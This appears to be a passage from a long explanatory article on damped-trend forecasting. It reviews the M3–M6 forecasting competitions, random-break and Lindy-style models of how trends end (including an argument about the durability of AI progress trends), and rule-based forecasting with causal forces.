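| Straight line | 74.6 | 83.0 | 114.5 |
| Theta | 73.6 | 77.8 | 93.5 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 74.2 | 78.1 | 80.8 |

After 20 years, Theta's forecast is almost 13 million higher and still rising. M3 scored yearly forecasts only up to six years ahead, so its results support weakening the trend of a typical business series but provide very little evidence about whether the trend should eventually stop.

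Makridakis and Hibon concluded that M3 confirmed their earlier findings in favor of simple methods. Hyndman points out that neither of the two best methods looked simple in 2000, when nobody yet understood how Theta worked. The only neural network in the competition did relatively poorly. In 2006 the NN3 competition tested more of them on 111 of the monthly M3 series, and none of the more than 60 algorithms beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman blames the short series. Each had at most 126 observations, which he considers too few to train a good neural network on that series alone.

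Smyl and colleagues have since achieved better accuracy on the M3 data than any of the original entrants, using a trend between linear and exponential. A stronger trend can therefore improve on M3's winners, as heavier damping can, when the method estimates the trend's shape carefully. However, the method's developers had an advantage, because researchers had already studied the data set for two decades.

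### M4

The fourth competition, in 2018, raised the number of series to 100,000 and added weekly, daily and hourly data. *The M4 Competition* compares 61 methods. Of the 248 contestants who registered, 49 submitted valid forecasts (Ankile and Krange, 2022, *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*). The organizers ranked the entries by a combination of the symmetric percentage error and the scaled error. They also ran standard methods as benchmarks, which makes M4 the largest direct comparison of damped and undamped trends.

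| M4 method | Symmetric percentage error |
|---|---|
| Winning hybrid | 11.4 |
| FFORMA, the runner-up | 11.7 |
| Theta | 12.3 |
| Average of three smoothing methods | 12.6 |
| Damped trend | 12.7 |
| Smoothing without a trend | 13.1 |
| Naive, seasonally adjusted | 13.6 |
| Holt's linear method | 13.8 |

The three smoothing methods in the average are the damped trend, Holt's method and smoothing without a trend. Damping reduced the error of Holt's method by about 8%, close to the 10% that Gardner and McKenzie found 33 years earlier using a different error measure and a hundredth as much data. Holt's method did worse than the naive forecast on this measure, but on the scaled error it beat both the naive forecast and smoothing without a trend. The damped trend still beat Holt's method on the scaled error, by 5%.

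The winner was a hybrid method by Slawek Smyl, who worked at Uber at the time. It uses exponential smoothing to estimate the level and seasonal pattern of each series, then a neural network to forecast how the series will move relative to its level. Because the network is trained on thousands of series at once, it can learn how trends usually continue, which a method fitted to one short series cannot do. The hybrid's error was 10% below that of the damped trend and 9% below that of the simple average.

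FFORMA, the runner-up, also learns from many series. It measures features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern, and uses them to weight nine standard forecasting methods. Ankile and Krange report that its error on the competition's combined measure was 14% smaller than that of an equal-weighted average of the nine. Five of the six entries that clearly beat the organizers' simple average were also averages.

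Most entries that used only machine learning did worse than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos suggest that these methods had too many parameters for series of at most a few hundred observations.

M4 was also the first of these competitions to ask for prediction intervals. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos applied automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA models to the M1 and M3 series and checked how often the models' 95% intervals contained the actual values. Coverage was only about 77% at some lead times and never more than 95%. This suggests that actual values will fall outside a damped trend's intervals more often than the stated level implies, even a few steps ahead. FFORMA, which is designed to give intervals of the right width, averaged 94.5% coverage.

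### M5 and M6

The two most recent competitions provide little evidence about damping, because trends matter much less in the data they used. M5, in 2020, used daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. Adding up the sales by store, state and category produced 42,840 series. Entrants forecast the next 28 days using past sales, prices and a calendar of holidays and other events. Over four weeks, the sales of a single product depend far more on the day of the week, the price and chance than on any long-run trend.

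The winning entry averaged several models built with LightGBM, software that combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Its error was about 22% lower than that of the organizers' best benchmark, exponential smoothing applied to each product in each store. The margin was much larger than in M4. But only about one in thirteen of the 5,507 teams beat the benchmark, so a team that chose a complex method at random would probably have done better with exponential smoothing.

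M6 ran from March 2022 to February 2023 and covered 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, entrants estimated the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth, the second fifth and so on, and chose investments. The benchmark forecast gave every fifth a probability of 20%. Most teams did worse than this benchmark, and the winner's forecasts were only about 2% better. When investors can see a trend in prices, they trade on it until little of it is left to extrapolate, with or without damping.

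### Does simple beat complex?

M1's organizers claimed that complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. Forecasters often put the lesson of the first three competitions more strongly, saying that simple methods beat complex ones. To see how much forecasting had improved, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos ran newer and older methods on the M1, M3 and M4 data. Their figures differ slightly from the original results, partly because there are several ways to average errors across series and lead times.

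| Symmetric percentage error | M1 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, seasonally adjusted | 16.6 | 15.8 | 13.5 |
| Smoothing without a trend | 15.4 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Theta | 16.8 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 15.6 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Average of automatic smoothing and ARIMA | 15.3 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| FFORMA | 14.4 | 12.6 | 11.8 |

Automatic exponential smoothing chooses for each series whether to include a trend and whether to damp it. FFORMA, which Hyndman helped develop, has the lowest error on all three data sets. But it improves on smoothing without a trend, a method from the 1950s, by only 6% to 9%, or 12% to 17% on the scaled error. Theta won M3 but does worse than the naive forecast on the M1 series, at least on the percentage measures, so a method that wins one competition by half a percentage point may well lose the next.

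ARIMA models now compare somewhat better with other methods than they did in 1979. Software now chooses among them automatically, using better statistical criteria. In the same comparison, the ARIMA models it selected were slightly more accurate than automatic exponential smoothing on the M4 series, but less accurate on the M1 and M3 series. Part of the weakness that Makridakis and Hibon found in 1979 may therefore have come from how people applied the models, as Chatfield suspected.

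Simple methods do best against complex ones when each method has to learn from a single short, noisy series. In a 2018 paper, Makridakis and two co-authors compared methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series and found the best machine-learning method less accurate than the worst statistical one. Complex methods have done better when they can learn from many related series. Amazon, for example, uses neural networks to predict a product's sales from the histories of similar products. The top two methods in M4 and the winning method in M5 also learned across series.

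Pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, take the idea further. Developers train a large neural network on a huge collection of series from many fields, and the network can then forecast a new series without being fitted to it, much as a language model can continue a text it has never seen. In fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks that Amazon researchers published in 2025, the leading pretrained models were more accurate on average than automatic exponential smoothing. "Simple beats complex" no longer holds as a general rule for choosing a forecasting method.

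These results don't overturn the case for damping. Many of the series in such tests are hourly, daily or weekly, with long histories and regular cycles, so a good forecast depends more on recognizing the cycle than on extending a trend. The M-competition data have been public for years, so developers may have trained a model on the same series later used to test it. A pretrained model can also learn to flatten trends if most trends in its training data flattened. A better test of damping compares methods that differ only in their trend, and in those comparisons the damped version has beaten Holt's method on average since 1985.

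### What nobody tested

None of the competitions scored yearly forecasts more than six years ahead. The longest quarterly forecasts reached two years and the longest monthly ones a year and a half. Within those limits, damped-trend and Theta forecasts are almost equally accurate, even though only the damped trend eventually levels off. The competitions therefore cannot show where a series ends up in the long run, which is where the two forecasts differ most.

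The organizers didn't choose the series for explosive growth either. They wanted a broad range of business, economic and population data, in which growth of a few percent a year is ordinary. How much the choice of trend changes a forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose one series grows 5% a year and another grows 4.5-fold a year, and a forecaster damps both on a log scale with a yearly φ of 0.9.

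| Multiple after six years | Undamped | Damped | Undamped ÷ damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5% a year | 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| Growth of 4.5-fold a year | 8,304 | 568 | 14.6 |

The wrong choice makes the forecast for the slow series wrong by at most about 9%, which is less than the typical error in M1 six steps ahead, but it makes the forecast for the fast series wrong by a factor of almost 15. An average over thousands of slow series contains very little information about which choice is right for the fast one.

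M1 provides a little evidence on exponential trends. Two of its methods could extend a constant growth rate because they could work with logarithms. The Box–Jenkins analyst took logarithms when a trend looked exponential, and a Bayesian method always used them. On the 20 yearly series in the sample of 111, both methods were about as accurate as smoothing with no trend, and the organizers suspected that the methods had extended the trend too far. But there were only 20 of these series, and the two methods differed from the competing methods in many other ways.

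Finally, the competitions mostly tested forecasting without knowledge of causes. Armstrong and Lusk explain in *The Accuracy of Alternative Extrapolation Models* that M1 used only extrapolation because it had no data on causal variables, though it did supply brief descriptions of the series. M2 gave forecasters a chance to use what they knew about the companies and economies involved. According to Armstrong, they did not use this knowledge, perhaps because they had no systematic way to do so. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos add that hiding the nature of a series may give averages of many methods an advantage over a model chosen for that series. A forecaster who knows why a series is growing, and what would have to change for the growth to slow, has information that almost none of the competitors used.

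## Why does damping work, and what does it assume about how trends end?

The damped trend began as a practical fix, and even in 2010 McKenzie and Gardner wrote that "we still have no compelling rationale for the damped trend". By then they had worked out two possible rationales, one about what happens when software fits the method to data and the other about how trends end.

### Eleven methods in one

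Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the damped trend to all 3,003 series from the M3-competition. They ran the fit twice, taking the starting level and trend first from a line through the first five observations and then from a line through all the data used for fitting. When a fitted parameter is exactly 0 or 1, the equations often reduce to a simpler method. If β is 0, for example, new observations no longer change the trend, so it can only stay at its starting value or shrink from there. Gardner and McKenzie counted eleven methods that the equations can produce.

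| What the fit selected, share of M3 series | Start from five observations | Start from all observations |
|---|---|---|
| Full damped trend | 43% | 28% |
| Starting trend that dies away | 41% | 42% |
| Holt's linear method | 10% | 2% |
| Fixed trend, undamped | 5% | 28% |
| No trend | 1% | 1% |

Some damping appeared in 84% of the series with the first set of starting values and in 70% with the second. It was least common in yearly series, at 71% and 57%, but still far more common than the roughly 20% Gardner and McKenzie had found in their small 1985 sample. The method seldom reduced to Holt's method or to smoothing without a trend, though they had expected it to do so often.

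In about two-fifths of the series, the fitted model had a starting trend that dies away. With φ = 0.9, such a trend has shrunk to 0.5% of its starting value after 50 observations, so the forecast is almost flat. Gardner and McKenzie say that many M3 series really behave this way. But a starting trend taken from a line through five noisy observations can also be badly wrong, and when β is 0, only damping can remove it. This may be one reason the fitted models were damped less often when the starting trend came from all the data.

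The choice of starting values had little effect on accuracy. The average symmetric percentage error was 13.5% with the first set and 13.8% with the second, compared with 13.6% for the damped trend in the original competition. The counts also include any φ below 1 as damping, even 0.99. Flexibility helps explain how one method can suit thousands of different series, but not why a weaker trend suited so many of them.

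### Trends that end without warning

The second explanation builds on an idea that Robert Brown, a pioneer of exponential smoothing, published in 1963. Brown thought that a simple model might hold for a stretch of time and then change, either smoothly or suddenly. McKenzie and Gardner applied this to the trend by replacing the constant φ with a random coefficient *A*ₜ:

Observation: yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + *A*ₜbₜ₋₁ + εₜ

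Trend: bₜ = *A*ₜbₜ₋₁ + a fraction of εₜ

Here εₜ is a random shock. At each step, *A*ₜ is 1 with probability φ and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, the trend continues with a small random change, and if it is 0, a new, unrelated trend replaces the old one.

Suppose a series stands at 100 with a trend of 10 per step, and the trend has a φ = 0.9 chance of surviving each step. If nothing else happens, the series two steps from now has a 10% chance of being at 100 (the trend ends at once), a 9% chance of being at 110 (it lasts one step) and an 81% chance of being at 120 (it lasts both). The average is 10 + 9.9 + 97.2 = 117.1, which equals the damped-trend forecast.

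The same reasoning works at any lead time. A trend has probability φʲ of lasting at least *j* more steps, and it adds b at step *j* only if it lasts that long. Step *j* therefore adds φʲb on average, the same amount the damped forecast adds. The shocks and the new trends average zero, so they don't change the result.

In this model, the damped forecast is an average over all the dates on which the trend might end. The trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) more steps on average, or 9 when φ is 0.9. The forecast's ceiling is the current trend multiplied by that average number of steps.

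This led McKenzie and Gardner to reverse their earlier view. They had thought that a straight line was the right forecast at short lead times and that damping corrected for its eventual breakdown. They now think it more realistic to assume that a trend can break at any time, so a straight line is only a good short-range approximation.

They also proved that the same forecasting formula minimizes squared error whether trends fade gradually or break at random, though with different values of α and β. We therefore can't tell from the damped trend's success in the competitions which of the two usually happens.

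### What the average hides

With φ = 0.9, a trend has a 35% chance of lasting ten more steps. Without noise or new trends, the example series could have the following values ten steps ahead.

| How long the trend lasts | Probability | Value after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at once | 10% | 100 |
| 1 to 3 steps | 24% | 110 to 130 |
| 4 to 6 steps | 18% | 140 to 160 |
| 7 to 9 steps | 13% | 170 to 190 |
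| All 10 steps | 35% | 200 |

The damped forecast is 158.6, but the most likely single outcome is 200, the value on the straight line. Each possible path follows that line until the trend ends, then flattens abruptly.

The median can also differ from the average. As long as φʰ is above one half, the trend is more likely than not to last all h steps, so the median outcome lies on the straight line. This holds for up to 6 steps with φ = 0.9 and up to 13 steps with φ = 0.95. Within that range, two forecasters who agree on the risk that a trend will end could publish different forecasts, a damped curve if they report the average and a straight line if they report the median.

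Uncertainty about when the trend will end also widens the range of outcomes. McKenzie and Gardner note that prediction intervals under their model are much wider than those of the standard damped trend, and suggest this may partly explain why published intervals are so often too narrow.

National incomes show how a smooth average can hide sudden breaks. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared countries' growth in income per person from one decade to the next. A country that beat the average by 3 percentage points in one decade beat it by only about 1 point in the next, which looks like damping. They also examined 28 episodes of growth above 6% a year. Of these, 21 had ended by the time the data stopped, and 19 of those were followed by slower growth. The median change was a drop of 4.65 points. Brazil's income per person grew by 5.2% a year from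 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years.

The slowdowns look sudden partly because the method divides each country's history into periods of steady growth at least eight years long, so even a gradual slowdown would appear as a step. Even so, a forecaster who in 1980 expected Brazil's growth to fade slowly would have been badly wrong.

After a fast episode, the median country grew by 2.1% a year, which suggests a weakness in the damped trend's ceiling. The ceiling exists only because the model's new trends average zero. If each step after the old trend ends added 2 on average in the earlier example, the forecast ten steps ahead would be about 167 instead of 159, and it would keep rising by at least 2 per step. For a quantity that tends to grow anyway, it would make more sense to damp the trend towards the quantity's usual growth rate than towards zero.

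### When growth compounds

The gap between the average and the typical outcome becomes very large when growth is exponential. Suppose a series is multiplied by *g* at every step until its trend ends, and then stays constant. The logarithm of the level behaves like the level in the earlier example, so the average logarithm follows the forecast damped on a log scale and has a ceiling.

The expected level itself may have no ceiling. The trend lasts all *h* steps with probability φʰ, and if it does, the series multiplies by *g*ʰ. This case contributes (φ*g*)ʰ to the average multiple, which grows without limit if φ*g* exceeds 1. If φ*g* is below 1, the average multiple levels off at (1 − φ)/(1 − φ*g*).

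The table shows a series that doubles at every step, with φ = 0.9, so that φ*g* is 1.8.

| Multiple of today's level | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median outcome | 32 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Damped on a log scale | 13 | 58 | 240 | 512 |
| Average outcome | 21 | 402 | 143,000 | none |
| No damping | 32 | 1,024 | 1,050,000 | none |

The top three rows describe the same beliefs about when the trend will end. After 20 steps, the average is about 600 times the log-damped forecast. Almost 90% of that average comes from the 12% chance that the trend is still intact.

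With φ = 0.9, the average outcome grows without limit once growth reaches about 11% per step. For a business series growing by 5% per step, the average levels off at 1.8 times today's value, not far above the log-damped limit of 1.6. For a series that doubles at every step, a forecaster has to say which of the three figures the forecast is meant to be. The median gives the typical outcome, but someone insuring against the consequences of very fast growth also has to consider the average.

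### Are older trends safer?

A trend's hazard is the chance that it will end at the next step, given that it has lasted until now. A constant φ means a constant hazard of 1 − φ, so a trend that has lasted fifty steps is as likely to end at the next step as one that has lasted five.

The evidence is mixed on whether US economic expansions become more likely to end as they age. Glenn Rudebusch, in a 2016 Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco Economic Letter, found that expansions since the Second World War did not. Diebold (2016), in *Hazard Functions for U.S. Expansions*, adds that before the war the chance of ending rose sharply with age. A later study, *Duration Dependence in US Expansions*, disputes the postwar result and finds that an expansion's age affects its chance of ending within a year or two.

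Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end in any given period. He offers this as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress and treat the trend as a black box. He starts from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last much longer. He imagines walking past a geyser that, according to its sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, but it would be quite likely if the last one had been ten minutes ago. He argues that, without other information, the median forecast for the remaining wait should equal the time already elapsed.

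Alexander applies the rule to AI by dating the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. He assumes a Pareto distribution, under which a seven-year-old trend has a probability 7/*t* of reaching age *t*. Its chance of reaching age 9 is 7/9, so its chance of ending within two years is about 22%. Its chance of reaching age 14 is one half, which matches the rule.

Under this distribution, the hazard at any age is 1 divided by the age. It is about 14% a year at age 7 and 7% a year at age 14. The forecast is still an average over possible ending dates, but the trend's contribution now shrinks more and more slowly. For a trend of age *a*, the average further growth after *h* years is

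*a* × ln(1 + *h*/*a*)

measured in years' worth of the current trend. This is damping without a ceiling. The table compares it with a constant hazard that starts at the same rate of one in seven a year.

| Average further growth, in years' worth of current trend | After 2 years | After 7 years | After 14 years | After 28 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | none |
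| Hazard falling with age | 1.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 11.3 | none |
| Constant hazard | 1.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

After six years, the longest lead time in the competitions, the two damped forecasts differ by only about 7%. The competitions therefore provide almost no evidence about whether old trends are safer.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that a trend's estimated hazard can fall with age even if its true hazard is constant, provided nobody knows how large the true hazard is. Each step the trend survives is evidence that its hazard is low. In the simplest version, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, every value of φ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, and a trend that has survived *n* steps has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of ending at the next. After seven yearly steps, the chance of ending within two more is 20%, close to Alexander's figure. A forecaster can therefore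 accept McKenzie and Gardner's model, with its constant φ, and still trust an old trend more than a young one.

Ord shows that the effect eventually fades if the hazard can't be arbitrarily close to zero, and in that case the forecast has a ceiling again. The effect persists if the hazard rises moderately with age and its size is uncertain enough, but not if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. The hazard might also rise this way for an exponential trend that draws on a fixed resource, because each doubling uses up as much as all the earlier ones together.

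### How much does "seven years" prove?

The 22% depends on the starting date. Alexander calls his choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary and also mentions 2017, which would lower the chance to 18%. Dating the trend from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, would lower it to 12.5%. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, so a forecaster who thinks growth sped up in 2024 has to start there. The trend would then be two years old, with a 50% chance of ending within two more years. It would be odd to more than double the estimated risk because progress had sped up, although "ending" could also mean another acceleration.

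Another difficulty is that people debate trends only after the trends have lasted long enough to attract attention. The physicist J. Richard Gott, who proposed the same formula in 1993, justified it by assuming that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that this works for a sample chosen without regard to age, since about half the dogs in such a sample will be in the first half of their lives. But it doesn't follow that a particular old dog has an even chance of doubling its age. In 1999 Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs, six of them over ten. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of those six that it wouldn't live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random. All six dogs had died by 2008, before reaching twice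 their 1999 ages.

Gott's successful tests are less impressive than they sound because his predicted ranges are so wide. Ord reports that 42 Broadway plays all closed within the 95% range Gott had predicted, but that range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, the method predicts that it will last another two months to 273 years.

If something has no typical lifespan, the formula holds at every age, so choosing an old example does no harm. Caves thinks people should use the formula only in this case. Dogs have a typical lifespan, and so do many human activities. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had gone 99 seasons without winning baseball's World Series, and Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going another 99. If all 30 teams were equally likely to win each year, the chance of another 99 seasons without a win would be 3.5%, and the Cubs did win in 2016.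 AI progress also has typical time scales, such as the time it takes to build a data center.

The growth episodes in Pritchett and Summers's data allow a rough test of Lindy's Law on real trends. Korea and China each had two fast episodes in a row, so the 28 episodes make up 26 unbroken runs. The method allows no run shorter than eight years, so if the law held, about half should have reached sixteen. Six runs were still too young to judge when the data ended. Of the other 20, only those of Taiwan, Korea and China reached sixteen years. Even if all six young runs eventually did too, the total would be nine of 26. National growth this fast evidently has a typical lifespan, perhaps because it often depends on catching up with richer countries. Some of the eight-year runs may really have been shorter, which would bias the test somewhat against the law.

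Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, and later that its age is the median forecast, but these can't both be true. Ord shows that each version implies a different Pareto distribution. If the age is the median, the chance of reaching age *t* is 7/*t*, and the average remaining life is infinite. If the age is the average, the chance is (7/*t*)².

| Assumption about a seven-year-old trend | Ends within two years | Median remaining life | Average remaining life |
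|---|---|---|---|
| Median remaining life equals age | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
| Average remaining life equals age | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| Constant hazard of one in seven a year | 25% | 4.9 years | 7 years |

Alexander's 22% is the figure for the median version. Under the average version, a seven-year-old trend is almost twice as likely to end within two years, and it is more likely to end soon than under a constant hazard. The average version also restores the ceiling, which on an ordinary scale is the average remaining life multiplied by the current trend. That is seven years' worth of growth in the last two rows, while the first row has no ceiling.

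## On which series does damping fail to help?

In the sample of 111 series that Gardner and McKenzie examined in 1985, damping reduced errors on the 23 quarterly and 68 monthly series but made almost no difference on the 20 yearly ones. The yearly series trended strongly, and the fitting procedure left about four-fifths of them undamped, which made the damped trend the same as Holt's method for those series.

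Twenty series are too few to show that yearly trends need no damping, and later fits to the larger M3 collection damped more than half of the yearly series. But the result does show that fitting φ can leave a strong trend undamped. Lewandowski's FORSYS system always damped the trend, and it damped noisy series most heavily because noise makes extrapolation riskier.

Lewandowski kept the formula secret, but the standard damped trend shows why such a system forecasts too low when a trend continues. If a series stands at 100 and rises by 10 at every step, a damped trend with φ = 0.9 forecasts 142 six steps ahead, 11% below the actual value of 160. Eighteen steps ahead, it forecasts 176, 37% below the actual 280. Noise is also an imperfect guide to how long a trend will last. It makes the slope harder to measure, but sales can swing widely from month to month around growth that continues for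 years.

### The telephone circuits

The damped trend's best-known failure was on a set of unusually steady series. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* (Fildes, Hibon and colleagues, 1998) used 261 monthly series, each counting one type of telephone circuit in service in one part of a single US state. About two-thirds of the series fell steadily. The forecasts were made from five different starting dates and reached 18 months ahead.

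The robust trend performed best. At every step it adds roughly the median of the past monthly changes, without damping, and a few freak months have little effect on a median. The damped trend did worse than even Holt's method. This was so surprising that Armstrong called for a replication, which Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008) carried out in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*.

| Average percentage error, 1 to 18 months ahead | 1998 study | Best version in 2008 |
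|---|---|---|
| Robust trend | 6.2 | not rerun |
| Simple smoothing plus a fixed trend | not tested | 6.2 |
| Damped trend | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Holt's linear method | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Theta | not tested | 7.6 |

A better search for the parameters alone lowered the damped trend's error from 9.7% to 7.8%. In about a quarter of the series, the trend had reversed early, which made the fitted damping too strong. Removing the data from before the reversal lowered the error to 7.2%. Fitting to absolute errors instead of squared ones, which reduces the influence of extreme months, lowered it to 6.8%. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz could not reproduce some of the 1998 figures for Holt's method.

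The reanalysis restored the usual ranking of the damped trend above Holt's method, but a constant, undamped trend still beat both. Theta, which halves the slope, did worst of the four methods in the 2008 column. Part of the damped trend's disadvantage may come from the error measure, because percentage errors penalize high forecasts and damped forecasts of a falling series usually lie above the straight line. The damped trend's error was only about 10% higher than the constant trend's, because φ could adapt to each series.

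Gardner and Diaz-Saiz also relied on knowing that forecasters expected these circuits to decline, which let them treat an earlier rise as irrelevant. But on the 1,001 M1 series, which are more varied, Fildes and colleagues found the robust trend less accurate than either the damped trend or smoothing without a trend.

### Putting causes into the forecast

Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, tried to turn such background knowledge into a procedure. They recorded five forecasting experts thinking aloud as they worked on real series, then wrote 99 if-then rules from these recordings and published findings. The rules produce a weighted average of four forecasts: the naive forecast, a straight line fitted to the whole history, Holt's method, and Brown's similar smoothing method. The weights depend on 18 features of the series, such as sudden jumps, unusual last observations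 and "causal forces".

Causal forces are the combined direction in which outside influences push a series. The analyst chooses one label for each series.

| Label | What the forces do | Example | Trend conflicts with them if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | push up | product sales | it is falling |
| Decay | push down | unit production costs | it is rising |
| Opposing | push against the trend | inventories | it goes either way |
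| Regressing | pull towards an average | a batting average | it moves away from the average |
| Supporting | reinforce the trend | perhaps house prices | never |
| Unknown | unclear | exchange rates | cannot be judged |

Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) report in *Rule-Based Forecasting* that an expert usually needs less than a minute to label a series. Holt's method extends the recent trend whether it points up or down, which amounts to assuming that the forces on every series are supporting. Yet the researchers never found a clear case of supporting forces in hundreds of series.

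If the forces agree with both the recent and the long-run trend, the rules extend the trend almost in full. Otherwise, they shift weight to the naive forecast and damp what remains of the trend. The damping rate rises by 5 percentage points if the forces are unknown, by 5 for each trend that conflicts with them, and by 10 if the recent trend has been unstable. Noise adds a little more. A rate of 10% leaves 90% of the trend in a forecast two years ahead and 81% in one three years ahead, so the rate works much like 1 − φ.

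If a straight line explains 90% of a series' variation and there are no other warning signs, these rules keep 92% of the trend six years ahead when the cause supports it. They keep 65% when the cause is unknown and 49% when it opposes both trends, even before the extra weight on the naive forecast. The same data can therefore lead to very different forecasts, depending on what the analyst knows about the cause.

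Collopy and Armstrong tested the rules on 90 yearly M1 series. Compared with an equal-weighted average of standard methods, the rules cut the median error by 13% one year ahead and by 42% six years ahead. Only part of this gain came from the labels. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) ran the rules on 104 series with and without the labels. Six years ahead, the median error was 19.6% for the equal-weighted average, 14.3% for the rules without labels, and 12.5% for the rules with labels, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from the other rules.

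The labels also helped only when the cause was clear. On 79 series with clear causes, they reduced the six-year error from 14.3% to 12.3%. On the other 25, where the two researchers disagreed or were unsure, the error rose from 13.0% to 13.9%, so guessing the cause may be worse than treating it as unknown.

### When the trend and the cause disagree

Armstrong and Collopy also tested a much simpler rule, ignoring any trend that conflicts with the causal forces. On 84 yearly M1 series whose trends agreed with those forces, the errors of Holt's method were about half as large as those of the naive forecast. They were about two-thirds as large on 22 series with unknown causal forces, and 10% larger than the naive forecast's on 20 series with conflicting trends. The pattern was similar in four other collections.

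| Median percentage error where trend and cause conflict | Lead time | Holt's method | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 yearly series | 6 years | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Product sales | 6 years | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| Economic and population series | 6 years | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| US Navy personnel | 18 quarters | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Epidemics in China | 6 years | 133.0 | 71.8 |

The last two rows provide little evidence about the value of causal knowledge. The researchers had no specific information on what drove the Navy series, so they counted every trend in the series as conflicting. They counted an epidemic's trend as conflicting as soon as growth began to slow, which requires no knowledge of medicine. In the other three collections, they labeled the causes themselves after the outcomes had occurred. Only about a fifth of the forecasts in those collections involved a conflict, so the rule would have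 reduced average errors by less than 4% one year ahead and almost 9% six years ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the rule with the 1980 bet between the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich bet that the real prices of five metals, which had been rising, would be higher in ten years. Holt's method also forecast sharp rises. The rule-based forecasts eventually turned downward, because better mining and substitute materials tend to push metal prices down. All five prices fell. But the researchers made these forecasts after the bet ended, and five metals over the same decade amount to little more than one test.

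Some series have causes that pull in opposite directions. Deaths on British roads, for example, depended on traffic, which was growing, and on deaths per kilometer driven, which safety improvements were reducing. Armstrong and colleagues forecast the two separately and multiplied the results, which gave a better ten-year forecast from 1967 than extrapolating total deaths. Splitting a series this way cut errors by 16% in 150 forecasts where tests on past data favored it, but raised them by 42% in 75 where the tests did not. Splitting is risky because errors multiply. If both forecasts are 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

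### Would a fitted damped trend have done as well?

None of these experiments compared the rules with the damped trend, but *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing* (Gardner, 1999) did so on the same 90 series. One year ahead, the damped trend had a median error of 2.8%, against 3.0% for the rules. Six years ahead, its error was 14.8%, against 11.9% for the rules. At that lead time the rules were more accurate in two of the three groups of series, and the damped trend in the third. The damped trend, with a single extra parameter, therefore matched the 99 rules at short lead times but was less accurate overall at long ones.

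That advantage can come from correcting distorted data before forecasting, as one of the damped trend's largest misses shows. General Motors lost about a fifth of its annual sales to a strike in 1970, the last year before the holdout. This created a false downward trend that damping could flatten but not reverse, so the method forecast a further decline. Sales instead more than doubled over the next six years. Collopy and Armstrong suspected from the plot that something unusual had happened, learned of the strike, and corrected the last observation before forecasting.

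On other series, causal knowledge would probably not have helped. One series rose by 47% over the first five years of the holdout and then fell by 75% in the sixth. Gardner thought no time-series method could have predicted this.

### The Golden Rule and its critics

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, combined the earlier findings into a checklist of 28 guidelines. Their general rule is to be conservative, and four of the guidelines cover when to weaken a trend.

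| Weaken the trend if | Papers measuring the effect | Average cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| the series is variable or unstable | 8 | 12% |
| the trend conflicts with its causes | 1 | 31% |
| the lead time is longer than the history | 1 | 43% |
| short- and long-term trends point different ways | none | unknown |

The two largest gains each rest on a single paper, so the evidence is strongest for noise, where the gain is smallest.

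Armstrong and colleagues define a conservative forecast as one that agrees with everything important that is known. They began by defining it as a forecast of less change, but abandoned that definition because existing knowledge sometimes implies a large change. For example, they argue that if a poor country has just removed major barriers to trade and investment, lowering its growth forecast would not be conservative. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated*, their 2015 reply to critics, keeps the newer definition. By this definition, damping a trend that has a well-understood and lasting cause can break the Golden Rule.

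Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, accepts the guideline on unstable series but has reservations about the other three. To know that a trend conflicts with its causes, a forecaster has to detect a change in the causes as it happens, or predict it. When Gardner forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, mergers and new redemption policies often leave him with a relevant history shorter than the forecast period, yet he has strong reasons to expect growth throughout. Pulling a recent trend back towards the long-term one is a mistake when a product's growth phase ends, because the recent slowdown is then the better guide.

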